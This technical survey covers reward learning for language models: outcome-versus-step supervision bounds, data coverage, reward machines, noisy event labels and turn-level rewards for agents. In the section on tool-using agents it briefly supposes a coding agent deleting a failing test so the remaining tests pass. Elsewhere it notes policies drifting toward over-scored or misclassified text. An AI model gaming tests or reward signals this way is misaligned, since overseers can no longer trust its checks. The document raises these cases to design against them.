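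Some methods label each step by sampling continuations and use the expected final score, a $Q$-value, as that step's reward. Training on the sum of these rewards can favour a worse answer. For example, if one three-step answer has expected scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 and another has 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the $Q$-values add up to 1.8 and 1.5, even though the second answer ends with the higher score. Advantages add up to the final score minus the starting value, so using them as rewards favours the second answer. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy as rewards preserves the optimal policy, and they construct a case where using $Q$-values leads to a loss of at least 1/3.

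### The cost of a single noisy label

A polynomial factor can still require a lot of data, and Ren and Xie (2026) work out how large it has to be in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so totals range from 0 to $H$, and give the learner one noisy label per trajectory, whose mean is the total reward. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general.

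In the hard case, the state is just the step number, and each step has two actions, one with an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$. The learner does not know which is which. The data policy picks both equally often, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The label is $H$ with probability equal to the total reward divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

Switching one action from worse to better raises this probability by only $\Delta/H$, and detecting such a small change takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ trajectories. Choosing the wrong action at a fixed share of the steps produces a loss of about $H\Delta$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$, so about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are needed.

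Ren and Xie compare this with an earlier lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for process supervision and conclude that outcome supervision needs $H$ times as much data. The difference is even larger on the two-action chain itself, where about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories would be enough with a noisy 0-or-1 label at every step, because each trajectory tests all the steps at once.

These results agree with those of Jia and colleagues, who allowed for polynomial factors. Noise accounts for much of the data needed on this chain. A learner that saw exact totals, as Jia and colleagues assume, could find the better action at every step by solving linear equations from $H+1$ suitable trajectories. Human comparisons are closer to the noisy case. However, the constants in the lower bound are tiny, so the bound shows how the data requirement grows with length but can't be used to work out how many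 labels to buy.

Ren and Xie's bound for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$ "up to preference-model constants", but those constants also depend on $H$. If scores keep the same scale as responses get longer, one of the constants multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by about 44,000 at ten steps, and it grows exponentially with $H$. As in Jia and colleagues' bound, this happens because comparisons give less information when the gap between scores is large.

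### When every step has to be right

Both results for totals rely on the score being a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider the same two-action chain with a score of 1 if every action is right and 0 otherwise. Only one of the $2^H$ action sequences scores 1, so a learner with at most $2^{H-2}$ trajectories (about 262,000 for 20 steps) has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 in the worst case. This problem is similar to Kausik and colleagues' combination lock without the clicks.

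$C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 2 here, but the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply, because the score is not a sum of rewards that depend only on the step number and the action. The reward becomes Markovian if the state includes one more bit, which records whether every action so far was correct. But a random sequence of actions is almost never correct all the way to the last step, so adding the bit raises $C_{\text{sa}}$ from 2 to $2^H$. A small memory therefore reduces the amount of data needed only if the memory states that matter appear often in the data.

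### How far back an outcome is informative

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by asking instead how many final outcomes one needs to tell whether an early step in a chain of reasoning contains an error.

In Emadi's model, each partial solution has an abstract state, such as the mathematical claims established so far, whatever their wording. Different abstract states can lead to the same next state, which blurs the difference between them. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how far apart the good and bad versions of step $t$ are at first, and let at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of this difference survive each later step. To keep the two error rates of a test below $\epsilon$ in total, one then needs at least

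$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, one can look back about 110 steps. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32. Emadi uses this to explain why value networks trained on outcomes sometimes give almost the same prediction for every early step.

Emadi says the setting lies outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. That is true of the lock, where random actions give $\eta = 1/2$ and a policy that gets everything right reaches states the data almost never contain. But blurring does not always mean poor coverage. A chain that has two abstract states and switches between them 5% of the time has $\eta = 0.81$, yet both states are common in the data.

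The two results are compatible even then, because a step that barely affects the outcome also barely affects the expected score. In the example with $\eta = 0.9$, an error 110 steps before the end changes the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, so a learner can achieve the good expected score that Jia and colleagues guarantee without locating that error. Emadi's bound also counts only the information in the outcomes. A learner that also observes the abstract states can learn how each leads to the next, and needs the outcomes only to score the last state.

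Locating the error still matters to anyone who wants valid reasoning as well as a right answer. Emadi shows that a few intermediate checks can help a lot, and that even spacing is best when every step blurs the signal equally. In a 100-step chain with $\eta = 0.9$, three evenly spaced checks reduce the factor $1/\eta^{H-t}$ for the earliest steps from about 38,000 to 14. Human step labels can therefore provide information that cannot be recovered by dividing up the final score. Jia and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, since its step labels are parts of the same total.

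### What the theorem gives for text

In the token-level MDP, the last state and action together make up the whole response. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is therefore as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They expect to see the improvement in settings such as robotics, where different trajectories reach the same state.

In the drain example, suppose the data policy writes each segment with probability 1/3, and the target policy always writes a warning, then an instruction, then filler. With prefixes as states, the target's last step has probability 1/27 in the data, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 27. With the three-state machine and the step number as the state, the target's least common step in the data is the instruction after an opening warning, which has probability 1/9, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 9. The final filler has a ratio of 5.4 because it starts from the "decided" state, which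 five of the nine two-segment prefixes reach.

For ten segments, with filler in every place after the instruction, the largest ratios are:

| State | Three segments | Ten segments |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 27 | 59,049 |
| Three-state machine and step number | 9 | 9 |
| Four-state machine and step number | 27 | 27 |

The four-state machine has a higher figure because it records success separately, and early successes are rare. To see the target's least common step about 100 times, a learner needs 900 ten-segment responses with the three-state machine and 5.9 million with prefixes.

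The smaller figure holds only if the learner is given the machine's states and transitions, along with a labelling function that works on free text. The candidate rewards must also depend only on the machine's state, the step number and the next event.

The data policy must also be Markovian on these states, which is a serious obstacle for text. Suppose half the data are WFI, which scores 1, and half are FWF, which scores 0. A reward of 1 for an opening warning and 0 for everything else fits these data exactly, but it scores FWI 0 when the true score is 1. Yet $C_{\text{sa}}$ is only 2, because half the data contain each step of FWI taken from the same machine state. The theorem's guarantee fails because the last segment depended on how the response had reached the "warned" state. Language models condition on the whole prefix, so their responses can easily have this dependence.

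A policy that always writes the same response is also an extreme target, since the KL-penalised optimum spreads its probability over all the successful responses. If the reference is the uniform data policy, the optimum makes no response more than 27/6 = 4.5 times as likely as it is under the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. With ten segments, 28,501 of the 59,049 responses succeed, so the limit is about 2.1. The data cover this optimum poorly only when good responses are rare under the reference policy. During training, however, the policy may move towards any response that the reward model scores too highly, including one that the data hardly cover.

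### How a network can share data between prefixes

A neural reward model does not treat each prefix as a separate entry in a table. Ren and Xie mention a weaker notion of coverage that takes this into account, by testing the data only against functions the model can represent. For scores of whole responses, one can write it as

$$\max_{f} \frac{\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(x,y)]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\mu}[f(x,y)^2]},$$

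where $f$ ranges over the errors that the model could make. If the model can give one score to successful responses and another to all the rest, every successful response in the data helps to estimate the score of WIF. The ratio falls from 27 to 4.5 for three segments, and from 59,049 to about 2.1 for ten, without a reward machine or any condition on how the data policy chooses each segment.

The model must already represent the right distinction, though. Suppose it represents only whether a response contains both a warning and an instruction. Twelve of the 27 responses do, so the ratio for WIF is even lower, at 2.25. But only six of those twelve succeed, so a least-squares fit to the true scores gives both WIF and IWF a score of 0.5, no matter how much data it uses.

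Pretraining probably teaches a reward model many useful distinctions, which would explain why the explicit models in Razin and colleagues' experiments could rank paraphrases they had never seen. Nobody can measure the relevant ratio in a trained network, so these theorems don't give the number of comparisons a real reward model needs. A developer can still test particular distinctions, for example by moving the warning after the instruction in otherwise identical answers and checking whether the score falls.

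## Which reward-machine methods work on text

In the drain example, a reward machine greatly improved coverage, but only for a learner that already had the machine and the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe four of the ways control researchers use such a machine, and other researchers have developed ways to learn one from data. Most of this work concerns agents in simulated worlds, whose current position reveals little about their past. A language model writing a single response can read everything it has written so far, and this changes which methods are useful.

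### Adding the machine state to the policy's input

The simplest method is to train on the product MDP, so that the policy sees the machine state $u$ along with the environment state $s$. This gives a robot information about its past that $s$ lacks. When a language model writes a response, the prefix already determines $u$ (the prefix WF, for example, puts the machine in the "warned" state), so adding $u$ as an input cannot improve the best policy.

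It may still make a good policy easier to learn. Yuan and Xie's puzzle models did much better when given the current board, even though they could have computed it from the moves. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in control. They used a large pretrained model to write a reward machine for each task, with a short instruction for every state, such as "pick up a blue key". They then gave the agent's policy a vector representing the current instruction.

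Each agent trained on up to ten grid-world tasks at once. An ordinary agent failed as the number of tasks grew. An agent given only the instruction vectors did slightly better, but its performance soon fell with more tasks. An agent given only the reward machine's rewards learned, but struggled because it did not know which subgoal was active. The agent given both kept a high success rate on all ten tasks.

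For a language model, the equivalent would be a note in the context, such as "warning already given". This would probably help less, because the grid-world agent benefited partly from receiving information it otherwise lacked.

### Reusing one experience for every machine state

The second method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), gets several training examples from one step. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, and the labelling function returns the events $\ell$. The learner then works out what would have happened from every machine state $\bar u$, and trains on the whole set

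$$\big\{\big(s,\bar u,\;a,\;\delta_r(\bar u,\ell),\;s',\delta_u(\bar u,\ell)\big) : \bar u \in U\big\}.$$

An agent that enters the office without coffee earns nothing, but it still learns from those steps how to finish the task, because they would have earned a reward if it had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that learning from such hypothetical rewards still converges to an optimal policy with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and action.

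The method needs environment states that can occur under different machine states. The drain example meets this requirement if the environment state records only the position and the latest segment. Adding an instruction from "two segments written, latest is filler" then earns 1 if the machine is in "warned" and 0 otherwise, so the learner can also learn about WFI from a sampled FFI. But if the environment state is the whole prefix, FF can occur only with the machine in "nothing yet", and pairing it with "warned" describes a text that cannot exist.

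A developer could replace FF with WF, which does put the machine in "warned", but this amounts to writing a new response, WFI, and scoring it. Anyone with the machine and the labels can do that directly. The developer would also have to recalculate the KL penalty, because the policy and the reference model may give an instruction different probabilities after WF than after FF.

CRM also requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Yang and colleagues find that value-based methods and off-policy methods with a learned value function remain largely unexplored for language models. Researchers could fill this gap, but doing so would not make prefixes recur.

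### Shaping rewards with the machine's own values

Shaping works on any text for which a machine is available. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any event. They calculate the value of each machine state by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, then use these values to build a potential. This method works for simple machines, whose rewards are numbers that do not depend on the environment state.

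With a discount of 0.9, the "warned" state in the drain example has a value of 1, because an instruction can follow at once. "Nothing yet" has a value of 0.9 because it is one step further away, and "decided" has a value of 0. If we use these values as the potential, with no discounting in the text itself, the rewards become:

| Response | First segment | Second segment | Third segment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
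| WIF (scores 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| WFF (scores 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| IWI (scores 0) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

An opening warning now earns a small reward immediately, and an unwarned instruction incurs a penalty of 0.9 as soon as it appears. The summed rewards still differ by 1, as the scores do. Toro Icarte and colleagues negate the values. In undiscounted text, this would leave the optimal policy unchanged but give early feedback the wrong sign, penalising the warning and rewarding the unwarned instruction. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses the values with a positive sign.

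These values don't depend on how long a response can be or what the policy tends to write. For example, after FF, the machine is still in "nothing yet" with a value of 0.9, although a three-segment response can no longer succeed. The values also provide no new feedback between events, which may be hundreds of tokens apart in a real answer. For robots, Parac, Ardon and colleagues add feedback between events using a model's estimate of how close the agent is to the next event. As with other shaping, receiving reward earlier doesn't help GRPO, because it uses only the total.

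### Splitting a task into subtasks

The fourth method trains a separate policy for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. If a task requires both coffee and mail, one policy learns to get the coffee and another learns to get the mail, and the higher-level policy can learn to start with whichever is closer. Each lower-level policy receives a bonus for causing its intended transition and a penalty for causing a different one.

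The subtask policies can be short-sighted. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office example, the policy for getting coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even when going to another would shorten the whole trip. On text, a policy rewarded only for producing a warning might write "Be careful!" and move on. This meets the reward machine's condition but may not help the reader or lead naturally into the instructions.

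A prompt can switch a language model between subtasks, so the model does not need a separate network for each one. Creus Castanver and colleagues do something similar with instruction vectors. Their agent solved a new task without further training when the task's subgoals resembled those of earlier tasks. For a single response, the higher-level policy would amount to an outline, which the language model can also write.

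### Learning the machine from traces

If nobody has written the reward machine, an algorithm can try to infer it from traces, which record the events in each episode and the rewards that followed. Corazza and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training a policy with the current machine and checking that machine against new traces. When a trace contradicts the machine, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits the traces.

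The usual version of this approach fails when rewards are noisy. If the same sequence of events earns 0.95 in one episode and 1.05 in another, no ordinary machine can produce both. If the traces differ in some irrelevant way, a learner may add states to fit the noise. Corazza and colleagues therefore let each transition return a probability distribution over rewards. A trace fits the machine if every observed reward lies within a known distance $\epsilon$ of the mean for its transition.

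They also assume that the noise doesn't completely hide the difference between two transitions. For example, they exclude a machine in which one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, because the second range contains the first.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so scores for texts with the same labels vary because of wording that the labels leave out. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy. Their proof suits noise that the agent cannot control, such as market prices, but a language model controls its own wording. If some phrasings of a warning score 1.2 and others 0.8, training will favour the first kind, and a machine that records only the average of 1 omits this difference.

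### Deciding what counts as an event

All these methods assume the labels are already available. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a robot is standing at the coffee machine. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) replaces hand-written code with a classifier trained on trajectories with labelled events. Developers could do the same for text if annotators marked the warnings and instructions in a set of responses.

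The annotators would have to agree on what counts as a warning. "Wear gloves" is one, but "some people wear gloves" may not be. They would also have to decide where each warning ends, because the machine changes state at that point. Contradictions are harder to label because they depend on two passages that may be far apart, so the labelling function itself must store the earlier claim.

The formal definition allows this, since the state is the whole prefix and the labelling function can read all of it. But the function could then output a single event, "first instruction, with a warning before it", and a one-state machine could give it a reward of 1, with all the memory in the labelling function. A small machine therefore shows that a reward needs little memory only if each label depends on a short stretch of text.

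Labeling mistakes can also persist. Suppose a classifier mistakes 5% of filler segments for warnings. If an answer contains ten filler segments before its first instruction, the machine has a 40% chance of wrongly entering "warned" and staying there until the instruction arrives. It would then reward an unwarned instruction because of a mistake made many sentences earlier.

Labelling errors can also lead a learner to infer the wrong machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, address this with a method called Prob-IRM. It represents the machine as a set of logical rules and looks for the rules with the lowest total of

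$$\text{length of the rules} + \text{penalties for the traces they fail to explain}.$$

Prob-IRM penalizes the learner less for failing to explain a trace with uncertain labels, so the learner can ignore a doubtful trace instead of adding rules to explain it. In grid worlds and continuous environments, it did about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines and better than a recurrent network trained with PPO. But the agent is told whether each episode succeeded, failed for good or is still unfinished, whereas with human preferences both the labels and the judgements would be noisy.

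### Keeping a belief about the machine state

When the labels are uncertain, the policy can use a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Parac, Ardon and colleagues do this for agents that see images. A language model writes the machine, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, decides which events each image shows. If $b_{t-1}(u)$ is the probability of machine state $u$ before the observed label $\tilde\ell$, the new probability is

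$$b_t(u') \;\propto\; \sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\ell:\,\delta_u(u,\ell)=u'} P(\ell \mid u)\, P(\tilde\ell \mid \ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the true label, $P(\ell \mid u)$ is its probability in state $u$, and $P(\tilde\ell \mid \ell)$ describes the labeller's errors. The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward so far.

In the drain example, suppose the classifier recognises 90% of warnings, mistakes 5% of filler for warnings and always recognises instructions. Suppose also that it reports a warning in the first segment. If warnings and filler are equally common, the machine is in "warned" with probability 95%. If only 5% of segments are warnings and 60% are filler, the probability falls to 60%, and an instruction in the next segment earns an expected reward of 0.6.

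In a gridworld, a robotics task and a 3D object-collection task, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with other rewards from vision-language models. The method still needs some correct labels, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the error rates by comparing the model's labels with them.

The formula also treats the errors at different steps as independent, given the true labels. But a text classifier that mistakes a certain sentence for a warning will make the same mistake each time the sentence appears, so repetition adds no evidence. Training would also push the policy towards such sentences, because they earn the reward for a warning. The classifier's error rate could then be much higher on the trained policy's responses than it was when measured before training.

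### Why a conversation is not one action

For text exchanges in which a user or a tool can respond, Zhang contrasts the token-level MDP with a turn-level process, where each action is a complete reply and the agent sees only part of the state. A tool may depend on a database the agent cannot read, and the agent cannot predict exactly what a user will say. These episodes are also much longer. Zhang gives about 500 tokens as typical of early RLHF responses, while agents in one set of software-repair experiments averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

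An agent does not choose the whole transcript, so we cannot treat the transcript as a single action. Suppose an assistant can either give a quick answer, which scores 1 with half of users and 0 with the rest, or ask a question first, which scores 0.6 with everyone. Let the reference policy choose each option half the time, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the single-action optimum multiplies each transcript's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Summed over the users' reactions, this gives

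$$\text{quick answer: } \tfrac12\big(e^{10} + e^{0}\big) \approx 11{,}014, \qquad \text{question first: } e^{6} \approx 403,$$

so the formula picks the quick answer about 96% of the time. But the assistant cannot make satisfied users more common. The correct formula uses the average score of each choice, which gives $e^5 \approx 148$ and $e^6 \approx 403$, so the best policy asks the question first 73% of the time.

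DPO has the same problem if it treats whole transcripts as single actions. Two users can receive the same quick answer but react differently, with one transcript scoring 1 and the other 0. The assistant's text is identical in both, so any policy gives them the same log-ratio, which can't match both scores.

A model can still be trained on one score per transcript, because the policy gradient estimate remains correct on average when users and tools reply, but the estimate can be very noisy. Zhang describes agents that learned from one reward per episode and ended up repeating the same safe behaviour.

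### Rewards for single turns

Researchers have therefore developed methods that evaluate each turn. Zhang's Turn-PPO treats each reply and the environment's response to it as one step. It outperformed ordinary PPO on an online-shopping task and on Sokoban. SWEET-RL trains a critic that has access to the correct answer and the rest of the episode. The critic's scores for individual turns then guide DPO-style training of a policy that receives only the usual text. Comparing replies to the same history by their expected final scores avoids the problem with the quick answer, because an expected score averages over luck.

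Transcripts alone may not contain enough information to estimate those expected scores. Zhang proves this with an example that can be pictured as a server with a hidden setting. The operator can see the setting, always uses command A when it is on and command B when it is off, and always succeeds. The transcripts show neither the setting nor what the other command would have done. They would be identical whether A works under both settings and B only when the setting is off, or B works under both and A only when it is on. Without seeing the setting, A is the better command to use in the first case and B in the second. Finding out which case applies would require restoring the server and trying the other command.

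### Machines for agents that use tools

Reward machines suit multi-turn agent tasks better than single responses because, in agent tasks, a program often records the important events. Suppose a coding agent may deploy its software only if the tests have passed since its last edit. The machine needs two states, "untested" and "passed", plus a final state for the end of the episode. A successful test run moves it to "passed", and an edit moves it back to "untested". Deploying earns a reward of 1 from "passed" and 0 from "untested". The machine stays the same size whether the agent works for five turns or a hundred.

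The methods that were of little use for a single response become more useful here:

- The machine state can add information if the transcript no longer fits in the model's context window or the tests run in the background.
- The same files can occur with the machine in either state, so what happens when the agent deploys them from one state is informative about the other. The policy must then see the files and the machine state instead of the full transcript, or the developer must edit the transcript to match.
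- With shaping values of 0.9 for "untested" and 1 for "passed", a successful test earns 0.1 and a later edit loses it again, so the agent cannot collect reward by editing and retesting in a loop.

The log is accurate only about the events it records. If the agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests may pass and the machine will move to "passed". To catch this, the developer would have to add an event for changes to the tests. Some events in a conversation, such as a user losing patience, have no log. For agents that mix both kinds of turn, Zhang describes a method that checks results with a program where it can and uses a language model to judge the rest. This method did better than either kind of reward alone.

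Language models can help write reward machines. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the machine and the code that detects its events, while a second model criticised the drafts and a person could step in. Agents trained with these machines solved three long grid-world tasks that all the baselines failed, and learned to gather the materials to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world. The event-detecting code can read the simulator's state directly. Software tools such as test runners and databases often give similar access because they return structured results, but a user's messages do not.

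### Automata and compilers as sources of feedback

An automaton can also supply the comparisons that people normally make. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton that describes a task to rank pairs of trajectories. It trains a reward function on these rankings, much as RLHF trains a reward model, and then trains a policy with that reward function. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a numerical reward for every transition. The paper reports that this method outperformed reward machines and other methods based on formal rules in grid worlds and continuous control tasks.

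One of their ranking rules is

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{subgoals completed} - w_d \times \text{distance to the next subgoal},$$

with $w_s$ much larger than $w_d$. On a grid, the distance is a count of squares. It is harder to say how far an unfinished answer is from its next warning. A second rule adds up estimated $Q$-values for the automaton's transitions. Jia and colleagues showed that adding up $Q$-values can favour a worse answer, so this rule needs checking on each new task. Alinejad and colleagues did find that their scores were strongly correlated with the quality of the trajectories.

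The most direct work on symbolic feedback for language models is *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), which uses compilers, solvers and similar programs to find the faulty parts of a model's output and converts the results into a reward for each token. In one task, small models translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++. The compiler identified the lines with errors, and a set of tests measured how well the program worked. For Google's CodeGemma-2b, the method improved compilation accuracy by 52.64% and functional correctness by 31.43% over supervised fine-tuning. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from token-level rewards, since training on one score per program might also have helped.

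The compiler serves as both a labelling function and a memory. It tracks the variables a program has declared and can report an error when a later line uses an undeclared one. But the reported line is not always the one to change, because the mistake may be a missing declaration earlier in the program. Jha and colleagues' method requires output in a formal language and a tool that can check each part of it. Ordinary answers about clearing a drain meet neither condition.

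### Fitting a machine to human comparisons

No published study appears to have fitted a reward machine to people's comparisons of language-model responses. Existing methods for learning reward machines need other inputs. Corazza and colleagues' method needs a numerical reward at each step; Parac, Nodari and colleagues' method needs a label showing whether each episode succeeded; and Alinejad and colleagues' method starts with a known automaton.

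Part of the problem is easy. Once we fix the labels and the machine's transitions, the score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{u,e} N_{u,e}(y)\, w_{u,e},$$

where $N_{u,e}(y)$ is the number of times event $e$ occurs in machine state $u$ and $w_{u,e}$ is the reward for it. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' counts. In the drain example, this means estimating nine rewards from nine counts.

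Choosing the transitions is harder. With three states and three events, there are 19,683 possible transition tables, and with ten of each, there are $10^{100}$. A learner would need a good search method, and because annotators are inconsistent, it would be hard to tell whether a mismatch came from a wrong machine or a noisy comparison. The labelling function matters even more, because a learner cannot discover that warnings must come before instructions if the function does not recognise warnings.

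Researchers could start with a narrow kind of preference, such as how answers give safety instructions, and train a reward machine and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons. They could then test both on new comparisons and on pairs of answers that differ only in where a safety warning appears. If the reward machine did nearly as well as the ordinary model, a few events and a small memory would account for most of those preferences. If it did much worse, the researchers would need to find out whether they had chosen the wrong events or whether people were responding to something that no short list of events describes.
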